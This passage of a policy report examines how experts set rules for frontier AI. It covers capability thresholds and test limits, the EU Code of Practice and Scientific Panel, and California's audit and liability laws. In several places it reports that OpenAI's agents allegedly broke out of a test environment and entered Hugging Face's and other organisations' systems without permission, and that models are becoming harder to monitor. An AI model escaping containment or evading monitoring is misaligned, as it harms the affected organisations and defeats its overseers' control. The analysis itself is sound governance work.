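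Suppose a committee had chosen a threshold of 40 hours in early 2025 because a working week seemed a natural unit. The best models were managing about one hour, so the committee would have thought it had plenty of room. After four doublings, in little more than a year, the models reached 16 hours. Getting from 16 to 40 takes another 1.3 doublings, or about four months at METR's rate. On that trend, a model would have crossed the threshold in the summer of 2026, but the test could not have shown it reliably. A developer could then have truthfully said that no reliable measurement put its model above 40 hours. Of the nine limits the invented committee proposed, the three loosest are beyond the test's range, and 16 hours is at its edge.

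Even within the test's range, revising the test can change whether a model crosses a threshold. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A model that had scored 9 hours could have dropped to 7.2, below an 8-hour threshold, without any change in what it could do.

Task length may also not measure the right thing. NIST illustrates this problem with claims about a model's mathematical reasoning that rest only on its accuracy at answering maths problems. Performance on long software tasks is similarly an indirect measure of the ability to improve AI. Clymer and colleagues, who used METR's trend in their projection, cautioned that such tests might overestimate or underestimate how far agents can automate AI research.

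The same weakness probably affects many of the developers' own rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks, and every policy in its original 2024 study set capability thresholds for abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons or automating AI research. Each threshold needs a test that can still detect when a model has reached it.

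A set of longer tasks would help, but it would be expensive. Timing three experts on each of fifty 160-hour tasks would take 24,000 hours of skilled work, which is about 12 years for one person or a few months for a large, well-paid team.

Formal standards organisations are poorly placed to keep up with this. An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, and committees normally review it every five years after that. The ballots on the two final drafts alone last 12 weeks and 8 weeks. At METR's rate, the time horizon would triple while national bodies were voting. Anthropic, meanwhile, moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 and then to Mythos 5.1 between March and September 2026. (The British institute had no access to the last of these in September, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, so even a quick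 test method would not have helped it.)

### Keeping a requirement usable

One remedy is to start the formal process with a better draft. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes how a NIST task group on testing develops "zero drafts" with outside organisations and submits them to the private bodies that write formal standards. This should shorten the early arguments, but not the ballots. ISO can also issue a Publicly Available Specification, which needs less agreement than a full standard and expires after six years at most, though that is still a very long time for a number tied to one set of tests.

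A more promising approach is to separate the parts of a standard that should last from the parts that will need revision. The main text could state the outcome, for example that no AI agent starts a large training run without a named person's approval. That outcome would still make sense if agents became 100 times more capable. A technical annex could hold the current test and threshold, and a small group could revise it every three months.

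Outcomes are harder to check than scores, however. As long as the test works, it shows whether a company's model scores above 8 hours, but an auditor has to infer the absence of unauthorised runs from logs and planted jobs. Outcome requirements also give the company more freedom to choose its methods, and a small developer may prefer specific instructions. The planted-job test is a reasonable compromise, because it measures whether the safeguard works without specifying how the company should build it.

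Standards revised on a schedule also need a way to trigger earlier revision if capabilities change sooner than expected. A standard could require a replacement test once the best model reaches a quarter of the current test's range. For a test with a 16-hour ceiling, the trigger would be 4 hours, which should give six months' notice if capability doubles every three months. The record suggests the notice would be shorter, since Claude Opus 4.5 was already past 4 hours in METR's January table and METR evaluated Mythos Preview only two months later.

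The standard therefore has to specify what happens if no valid test is ready. The cautious rule is to treat the threshold as crossed and require the safeguard until the developer shows that its model is still below the threshold. This would remove the advantage that a developer gets from an exhausted test and give it a reason to help pay for a new one. The rule would sometimes impose safeguards on models that don't need them, so adopting it is another value judgement. It seems justified when the safeguard is monitoring, but much less obviously so when the safeguard is halting development.

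For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference report similarly recommends setting capability thresholds before deployment, keeping the ability to roll back or shut down a system, and reassessing priorities as evidence accumulates. It does not specify the thresholds.

Frequent revision gives a lot of power to whoever writes the annex. A developer that wants a looser test would have four chances a year to ask for one, and few outsiders would follow every change. A standard could limit this power by letting the group replace a test or tighten a threshold on its own, but requiring a public decision to loosen one.

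## Independent experts drafting rules for a regulator in the European Union

In the European Union, 13 independent experts spent ten months writing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which they finished in July 2025. The Code sets out requirements for AI developers, and the experts knew that a regulator would later enforce the underlying law. Developers can decline to sign the Code, but the legal duties it interprets apply to them either way.

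### The duties that the Code interprets

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model and have a copyright policy, among other things. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, these duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order.

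CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* says that Article 56 of the Act provides for a code to turn these general duties into working rules. The Code is meant to serve until the European standards organisations write harmonised standards for the same duties. The AI Office (2024), the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, said in its call for participants that developers may also prove compliance in some other adequate way.

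In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge describe a dilemma for the EU. Lawmakers want outside experts to write technical rules because the experts know more and can update a standard faster than a parliament can amend a law. But a rule on discrimination or safety is also political, so lawmakers want to keep control of it. The Commission admits that it has intervened in the formal standards organisations in exceptional ways, including by taking part in working-group discussions.

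The Commission had less need to intervene in the Code because it had stronger powers from the start. Its AI Office appointed the experts and would judge whether their text was adequate. If the text was unfinished or inadequate, the Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules of its own. This threat presumably helped to keep developers involved, since they would have faced rules even if they had refused to cooperate.

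### A thousand participants and thirteen authors

The AI Office invited participants in July 2024 and received nearly 430 submissions to a public consultation. In September it chose the 13 chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had applied. About 1,000 people and organisations took part, including companies, academics, campaign groups and government observers.

The experts split into four working groups, which the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) lists as transparency and copyright, identifying and assessing systemic risk, technical ways of reducing that risk, and governance within companies. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures.

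The chairs' job was to synthesise what participants told them. Participants did not vote on the text, and no bloc could veto a sentence, so the procedure was closer to that of Bengio's International AI Safety Report than to that of an ISO committee. This let the drafters finish a long document in less than a year, but participants had little recourse if a chair read their comments and disagreed.

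The timetable was tight. The chairs published a first draft on 14 November 2024, and the working groups began discussing it four days later. Participants could speak at the meetings or send written comments within two weeks. A second draft followed on 19 December and a third in March 2025. The chairs wrote in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they needed more time for consultation and deliberation.

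The AI Office had originally expected the final code of practice in April, and the Act's deadline was in early May, but it did not appear until 10 July, 23 days before the duties it explained took effect. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* describes persistent complaints from industry groups, which mostly found the text too restrictive, and from civil society and safety advocates, who found the drafters too deferential to technology companies.

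### How the rule on outside testing changed

The requirement for independent testing became firmer between the first and third drafts. Under the first draft, developers were to have independent experts assess their models before and after release, but the loose wording left much to each company's judgement. The third draft made outside assessment before release a separate commitment, with an exception for models that could be deemed sufficiently safe.

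The final text kept the requirement and spelled out two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. When the chairs cut the third draft's 16 safety commitments to ten, they moved the requirement from the main commitments to an appendix, which signatories must also follow.

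The drafts did not attribute changes to particular participants, so the evidence for who wanted what is indirect. The firm requirement is closer to what safety advocates wanted, and the exceptions to what developers wanted. The second exception also has a practical defence, because few organisations can test a frontier model and a shortage of evaluators could otherwise block a release. But a company may fail to find a qualified evaluator because it offers poor access or a two-week deadline, so a regulator would have to check whether the search was serious.

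By November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, was treating the requirement for external testing as law. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts to test them. The Act's article on systemic risk requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not say that outsiders must do either, and its preamble mentions internal or independent external testing, as appropriate. The experts chose the stricter reading, which a developer that hasn't signed the Code could still dispute in court.

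### The complaint about privileged access

Besides joining the working groups, developers took part in the drafting through separate workshops with the chairs. The first was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft.

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, attacked this arrangement. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports their claim that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and used them to weaken the rules. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* names Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies accused. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes a confidential lobbying paper, obtained by the groups, in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US government's mission to the EU had also written to the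 Commission to object to the Code.

In June the two groups filed a separate complaint with the European Ombudsman, alleging that consultancies hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest and that the Commission had failed to respond when they raised the issue, according to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argued that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access just as the text was being finalized.

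The Commission had defended the workshops in advance. Its *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) describes developers as the main addressees of the Code under Article 56, who were therefore entitled to discuss its content in workshops as well as in the working groups. The Commission had also promised to share the minutes with all participants.

There is a reasonable case for talking to developers separately, because they would have to carry out the measures and they alone knew whether some of them were feasible. But the complaint about unequal influence remains. If 250 people shared a two-hour working-group meeting equally, each would have less than half a minute, while a company in a small workshop could explain its objections at length and answer the chairs' questions. Minutes of the workshops help others reply only if they are detailed and arrive before the next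 draft.

The available evidence shows unequal access much more clearly than it shows what effect that access had. The developers did not get everything they wanted, since outside testing stayed in the final text and Meta rejected it. That does not show the process was fair, because a company can win many concessions and still refuse to sign. Publishing each developer's requests with the chairs' reasons for accepting or rejecting them would have settled more of this argument than the minutes could.

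### Who signed, and what they gained

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code was adequate shortly before the duties took effect in August.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* says signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than developers that prove compliance in other ways. A signatory can show the AI Office that it followed the Code, whereas Meta, which has not signed the Code, has to show in its own way that its methods satisfy the Act. However, Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* cautions that following the Code is not conclusive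 evidence of compliance.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must find another way to satisfy the Act. OpenAI had a freer choice when it admitted its embedded evaluators, because it could have turned them away and still met its legal duties. A provider of a general-purpose model that infringes its duties can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

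### The Scientific Panel

Writing the Code was a temporary job. On 1 June 2026, almost a year after asking for applicants, the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to give continuing advice on enforcement.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. The Commission selects them for expertise, independence and balance, with one to three from each participating European country where suitable people apply. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. That leaves at most 12 seats for the rest of the world, where most frontier developers are based. Americans hold two of those seats.

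Members cannot be employed by, or under contract to, an AI provider if this could affect their independence. They must declare their interests, including relevant interests of close family, and the Commission must publish the declarations. Critics of the UN panel had asked for the same thing.

Conflicts of interest remain even when experts disclose them. The European Commission's list of members includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk, who has worked at METR. OpenAI named both organisations as embedded evaluators in November. The rule covers an expert's own contracts, but it is less clear how it applies to an agreement between a developer and an expert's organisation. Excluding everyone from such organisations would deprive the panel of some of the few people who have tested frontier models. Outsiders can at least read the declarations and object when one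 of these members works on a case involving OpenAI.

Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald are on the panel and also helped write the Code. They know what the drafters meant, which is useful when a company disputes a phrase, but they may be slow to see the faults in their own text.

### How an alert works

The panel's most distinctive power is to issue a qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if it thinks that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk and should carry the heavier duties.

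The panel does not need consensus to act. With all 60 seats filled, the regulation implies these numbers:

| Action | Members needed | What the AI Office can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request a developer's documents through the Commission | 20, plus the rapporteur leading the task | Refuse, with reasons |
| Send a qualified alert | 31 | Start enforcement measures or close the alert |

The AI Office has two weeks to deal with either, not counting time spent waiting for further information it has requested. It must consider an alert, whereas no developer has to consider a UN report. The Office does not have to agree with an alert, and the regulation doesn't expressly require it to publish its reasons for closing one.

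The secrecy rules could make a good alert hard to pass. If a developer hands over documents at the panel's request, only the rapporteur and the contributors on that task may see them, normally three people in total. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 of the members voting for it would have to rely on what those three could tell them without breaching confidentiality. The restriction protects trade secrets, and perhaps details that would help an attacker, but it weakens the panel's judgement on alerts, where that judgement matters most.

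Another weakness is that members receive a fee only for tasks the AI Office has requested, though they can also prepare alerts on their own initiative. Busy academics are more likely to finish the paid work first, which gives the AI Office some influence over the panel's agenda.

### What the panel had done by November 2026

The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026, almost three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Members discussed loss of control, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI systems that improve themselves.

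They then helped to write questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, which the AI Office sent on 6 November. The office asked the companies to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU had been affected and what they had changed in their safety practices (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). The questions also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

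The panel held its first regular meeting in person on 23 November. It was still deciding the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no qualified alert. Five months is not long for a new body of 60 part-time advisers, but by then the duties on developers had applied for more than 15 months.

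### Where industry has its seats

Companies are represented on a separate body, the Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed on the same day as the panel. The Brussels Times reports that its members come from industry, including start-ups and small firms, and from universities and civil society. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent roles, as do standards organisations. The Forum advises on the AI Act more broadly than the panel does, including on standardisation and practical difficulties in applying the law, but it cannot issue qualified alerts.

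Members of the AI Act Advisory Forum openly represent interests. At the Forum's second meeting, on 16 November, they elected a co-chair from a Portuguese analytics company to represent commercial views and one from a digital rights organisation to represent non-commercial views, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. They also discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice.

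The division resembles the compromise that the Oxford Martin researchers had suggested to the UN, in which companies would have their own advisory council. It lets a company explain that a rule is unworkable without giving its employees a vote on whether the company's model is dangerous. The Forum's structure does not stop developers from lobbying the Commission directly, as they did over the Code.

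### What the law adds and what it cannot supply

In May 2026, before its enforcement powers began, the Commission relied on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while Anthropic had not given access to Mythos after four or five meetings about it. The British institute, which has no power to compel anyone, had already tested Mythos.

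The Commission's position changed in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission made its first formal requests for information on 29 August, covering safety, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and the Act ultimately allows the Commission to restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market.

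Companies also have to report serious incidents, but the Commission has not learned of all of them this way. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quoted an official in July as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. In November Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Both accounts can be true if the companies disclosed the breaches they had found, since they could not report those they had not noticed.

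Whether the law covers the most worrying incidents is also unsettled. The Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. A Commission official told reporters that the rules would apply once a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, this broad reading could cause the first legal fights with the companies. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that it does not cover the attack, but OpenAI could reply that it never intended to test anything on Hugging Face. The experts can explain what the agents did, but a court would decide whether the Act applied.

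The AI Office is also short of staff, with only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. In November, civil society groups and several researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

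The Commission can appoint members of the Scientific Panel to evaluate a model on its behalf. This would add expertise quickly, but it would not stop tests from becoming ineffective as models improve, and the panel had only begun to define the scope of its work on evaluations. The members with the most experience testing frontier models are also the most likely to come from organisations that already work with the model's developer.

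## How voluntary standards come to bind developers

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so most expert guidance for American developers is voluntary. Ignoring it can still become expensive, because judges, buyers and insurers can take a standard into account even where no law refers to it. The last column of the table matters most for frontier AI, which has few accepted standards.

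| Route | Who acts | What triggers the consequence | If no accepted standard exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference in statute | A legislature, then a regulator or attorney general | The company breaks a duty that refers to the standard | The company describes its own practice |
| Reasonable care | An injured person, then a judge or jury | A lawsuit over harm | Each side's experts argue about what a careful company would have done |
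| Reduced liability after an audit | The developer hires an auditor; a court weighs the audit | A lawsuit over an audited model | The auditor chooses the criteria |
| Procurement | A government or corporate buyer | A bid or a contract renewal | The buyer writes its own questions |
| Insurance | An insurer | An application for cover | The insurer charges more, excludes AI or declines |
| Public commitments | An attorney general or a misled customer | The company breaks a promise it made in public | The court has only the company's own wording to go on |

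### A statute that asks developers about standards

California's SB 53 is the main American example of a law that refers to such standards. Its heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, these developers must each publish a safety framework that describes how they approach incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

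The duty is only to describe an approach, so a developer could comply by writing that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and found it of little use. California Assembly staff noted in their analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. The phrase "industry-consensus" also allows developers to supply the best practices themselves, for instance through the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

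Once a company puts a standard in its framework, it has to follow that standard. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, except for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

Because developers are legally bound by the promises they publish, a precise promise is riskier than a vague one. A developer that promises to test its monitoring with 299 planted jobs every quarter breaks the law if it plants only 250. If a competitor promises only to "draw on emerging best practice" and plants none, it is hard to say what it has broken. This gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. A developer can also drop a standard it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

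An earlier draft of the bill, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, to check whether each large developer had followed its own protocol. The final text only requires a developer to report how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, and the developer may report that none did.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the general approach in *Trust but Verify*. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and Illinois's SB 315 goes further on checking by requiring audits from 2028. Auditors there will need a standard to audit against. If experts haven't agreed on one by then, the obvious choice is the company's own framework, and a company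 could then pass its audit even if that framework is inadequate.

### What a careful developer would have done

Courts can use a voluntary standard even if no law refers to it. Under California's basic rule, as the state's Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's systems and a patient came to harm, the patient could sue the developer, and a jury would have to decide what a careful developer would have done. Jurors could compare the developer's conduct with a published standard and treat compliance as evidence of care or non-compliance as evidence of carelessness, though neither usually settles the case.

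An industry cannot escape liability simply by agreeing on a low standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Most tug companies did not supply radios at the time, but a federal appeals court still held the tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Where no accepted standard exists, each side in a lawsuit hires experts and the jury chooses between them. The verdict gives the next developer poor guidance. Policy researcher Dean Ball observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that most injury suits end in dismissal or settlement, so courts rarely explain what care required. A standard could still affect settlements, since lawyers on both sides would try to predict how a jury might use it.

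Negligence law also applies only when someone has been hurt, so it does nothing about near misses. It does very little about a disaster so large that the developer could not pay for the damage.

### Dean Ball's bargain

Ball would remove much of this uncertainty by having the government authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from suits over what their customers did with their models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to defraud pensioners, the pensioners could sue the criminal but not the developer. Several certifying bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, so the scheme does not need experts to reach a consensus, and two certified developers might have met quite different standards.

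Ball's case rests on AI's many uses. Liability usually depends on whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and he thinks it is hard to say which misuses of human-level intelligence would be unforeseeable. He points out that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He also notes that in the 1980s, unpredictable liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and even municipalities unable to afford insurance, or in some cases to get it at all.

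The comparison with telephones is weaker than it looks because, as Ball himself notes, many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country. But a certified AI developer would get similar protection for satisfying a private body of its choice.

That choice also means a strict certifier could lose customers to a lenient one. Ball expects this and would have the government oversee certifiers to guard against a race to the bottom. But he also argues that government is unlikely to adapt fast enough to regulate frontier AI directly. Telling a rigorous certifier from a lax one would require much of the same expertise. People harmed by misuse would also lose the defendant most able to compensate them.

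The bargain would also have mattered little in the Hugging Face attack, because no customer misused OpenAI's agents. Ball wrote in 2025 that few people would dispute OpenAI's liability if one of its models escaped a secure test environment and began defrauding strangers. Something close to this happened a year later. He would leave such cases to the ordinary courts. This seems right, but it means the scheme's main reward has little to do with loss of control, the risk that worries many safety researchers most.

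Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) lists as the source of California's SB 813, and has since joined OpenAI. Neither fact refutes his argument, although a developer would benefit from it.

### What California enacted instead

Early amended versions of SB 813 came close to Ball's bargain, but the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the protection shrank. The bill began in February 2025 as a measure on occupational therapists' records, and Open States dates its first two amendments to March and May 2025.

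| Version | What a certificate or audit does for a developer facing a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | It is an affirmative defence, which can defeat the claim |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, unless the injured person shows otherwise |
| Enacted September 2026 | It is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The enacted wording may even give a developer a reason to avoid audits. An auditor's report has to describe any deficiencies and how to fix them, and an injured person's lawyer could use the report against a company that had not fixed them. Lawyers writing for Mondaq think courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but they admit that the meaning is unclear. The clause applies only to audits under a standard that the state has identified, so it will have little effect until the state identifies one.

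SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), which must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. A developer may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and the developer cannot control the IVO. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

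California will approve independent verification organisations (IVOs) without having to write a safety standard. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. Under an earlier version of the legislation, described in a California Assembly analysis, a state commission would have set a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", but legislators removed both.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day, 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of a company's controls for complying with California law must first register with the agency. Registered auditors may not take on a company if they have an interest that could reasonably impair their objectivity, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. The agency can deregister auditors who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general.

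The rule on auditors changing jobs became weaker as the bill progressed. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier draft barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer afterward therefore has a reason to be lenient.

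The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature", arguing that the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal. The Chamber was right that the standards were missing. But without a register, anyone could have called themselves an AI auditor until standards existed, and rules on conflicts of interest can be set before there is agreement on how to test a model.

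Neither law requires any developer to buy an audit. Nine days after signing them, Newsom asked whether some should have to. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) first brings the agency's own deadlines forward, so that the criteria for IVOs are due by 1 May 2027 instead of January 2028, and the register by 1 December 2027 instead of January 2029. (The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029, because a governor cannot amend a statute by order.) It then told the agency to consult national experts and recommend by 16 November 2026 whether the state could and should:

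- make large frontier developers host IVOs on site for periodic audits;
- have their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified;
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would keep testing;
- add loss-of-control incidents to those that companies must report.

The order revives parts of a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). On 23 September he named four advisers (Newsroom America, *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight*, 2026): Jason Goldman, the first White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised the US AI Safety Institute. All four have relevant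 experience, but they had less than eight weeks. That might be enough to judge whether on-site audits are practical, but it is very little time to work out whether a kill switch would stop a model that had already reached computers outside the company.

Under the second proposal, IVOs would decide which standards were adequate for verifying a developer's documents. If a developer could choose its own IVO, it would also have some choice over the standard.

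### Buyers and insurers

A buyer can demand more than the law does without waiting for experts to agree. On 30 March 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom told two state departments to recommend, within 120 days, new certifications for companies that sell AI to the state. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) describes a scheme in which sellers would have to attest to their policies and explain them. The firm calls the order legally modest. R Street's *California's AI Contradiction* criticises the order for applying stringent standards without an analytical foundation. That criticism seems premature because the order only asked for recommendations, but it would be much stronger if the departments turned untested requirements into conditions of sale.

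A developer that fails such a certification loses the contract. One that sells mainly to consumers and private companies could decide not to bid and go on training its models as before. Procurement works better when many large buyers require the same thing, which again depends on a standard they all accept.

Insurers have a direct interest in safety because they pay when precautions fail. American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories from the 1890s, and manufacturers came to want its mark on their electrical goods. Insurers could similarly give AI developers a reason to seek audits by charging less to those that pass. If an insurer sold a developer $100 million of cover and believed that an audit would cut the yearly chance of a full claim from 2% to 1%, its expected yearly payout would fall from $2 million to $1 million. It could offer most of that saving as a discount.

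But those percentages are invented, and no insurer has the claims history to calculate real ones for frontier AI. The incentive also stops at the policy limit. SB 53 addresses catastrophes that would kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and an insurer with a $100 million limit would lose the same amount whether the damage was $1 billion or $50 billion.

Insurance may work sooner for businesses that use AI agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the accountants' association AICPA and the company AIUC. It combines a SOC 2 examination (a common review of how a company protects its customers' data) with technical tests of AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter, which suits a technology that changes this fast. However, the tests cover agents that businesses use, and a frontier developer's most dangerous model may be one it has not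 yet released.

### Promises that a court can enforce

Companies also bind themselves through public commitments. In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, developers pledged to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether those controls work. An independent committee of the board would oversee the findings and the company's response.

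Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. For example, an assessor might have helped design the controls under review or agreed to leave the largest risks out of scope. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter rules on who qualifies, but she is right about the gap.

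Desai proposes minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest, outside review of assessors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. This remedy needs more care, because if accreditation followed the practices of financial auditing, it would favour established assurance firms over small research groups such as METR, which have much more experience of testing frontier models. Desai accepts that the work needs expertise in both assurance and model testing.

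The accord is voluntary, but a company that advertises its safety practices and doesn't follow them may break older laws against deceptive business conduct. An attorney general can bring such a case without finding anyone who was injured. California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is partly a case of this kind. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The state also claims that unsafe testing is a public nuisance because its potential harm outweighs its social value.

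Press accounts of California's complaint against OpenAI mention no expert or industry standard that the company allegedly broke. Attorney General Rob Bonta relies instead on what OpenAI knew. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. A judge or jury would have little agreed guidance for deciding what counts as proper oversight.

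OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press report *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). This resembles the tug owners' argument but might be stronger, because the tug owners neglected a precaution that was cheap and already on sale, whereas nobody has a reliable method for controlling highly autonomous agents. However, keeping a test environment off the internet is not a new idea.

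If there had been an accepted standard for isolating test environments, OpenAI could have answered the charge of carelessness strongly by showing that it had complied, and Bonta would have had less to prove if the company had ignored it. The American centre CAISSI published its incident-handling practices only in October, three months after the attack, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI should have done in July.

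Voluntary standards could matter more for the remedy. The fines look small, at $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated each of the 80 incidents that Bonta cites as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000 in fines, although the court could count violations differently and the state also wants any profits from the alleged misconduct. The injunction the state seeks could be far more important. No court has ruled yet, but a judge who ordered OpenAI to change its testing would have to specify how, and could borrow from CAISSI's practices. OpenAI would then risk contempt of court if it ignored those practices, which had previously been only advice.

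## What developers know that outside experts do not

A judge who ordered OpenAI to change its testing would need advice from people who know how OpenAI tests its models, and most of them work at OpenAI. Expert bodies have the same difficulty when they write rules for frontier developers. People often complain that expertise is concentrated in a few companies, and they may be referring to any of five things: skilled people, unpublished results, access to unreleased models and to the internals of released ones, computing power, and records of what has gone wrong. The gap between developers and outsiders is much larger for some of these than for others.

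### Five kinds of concentration

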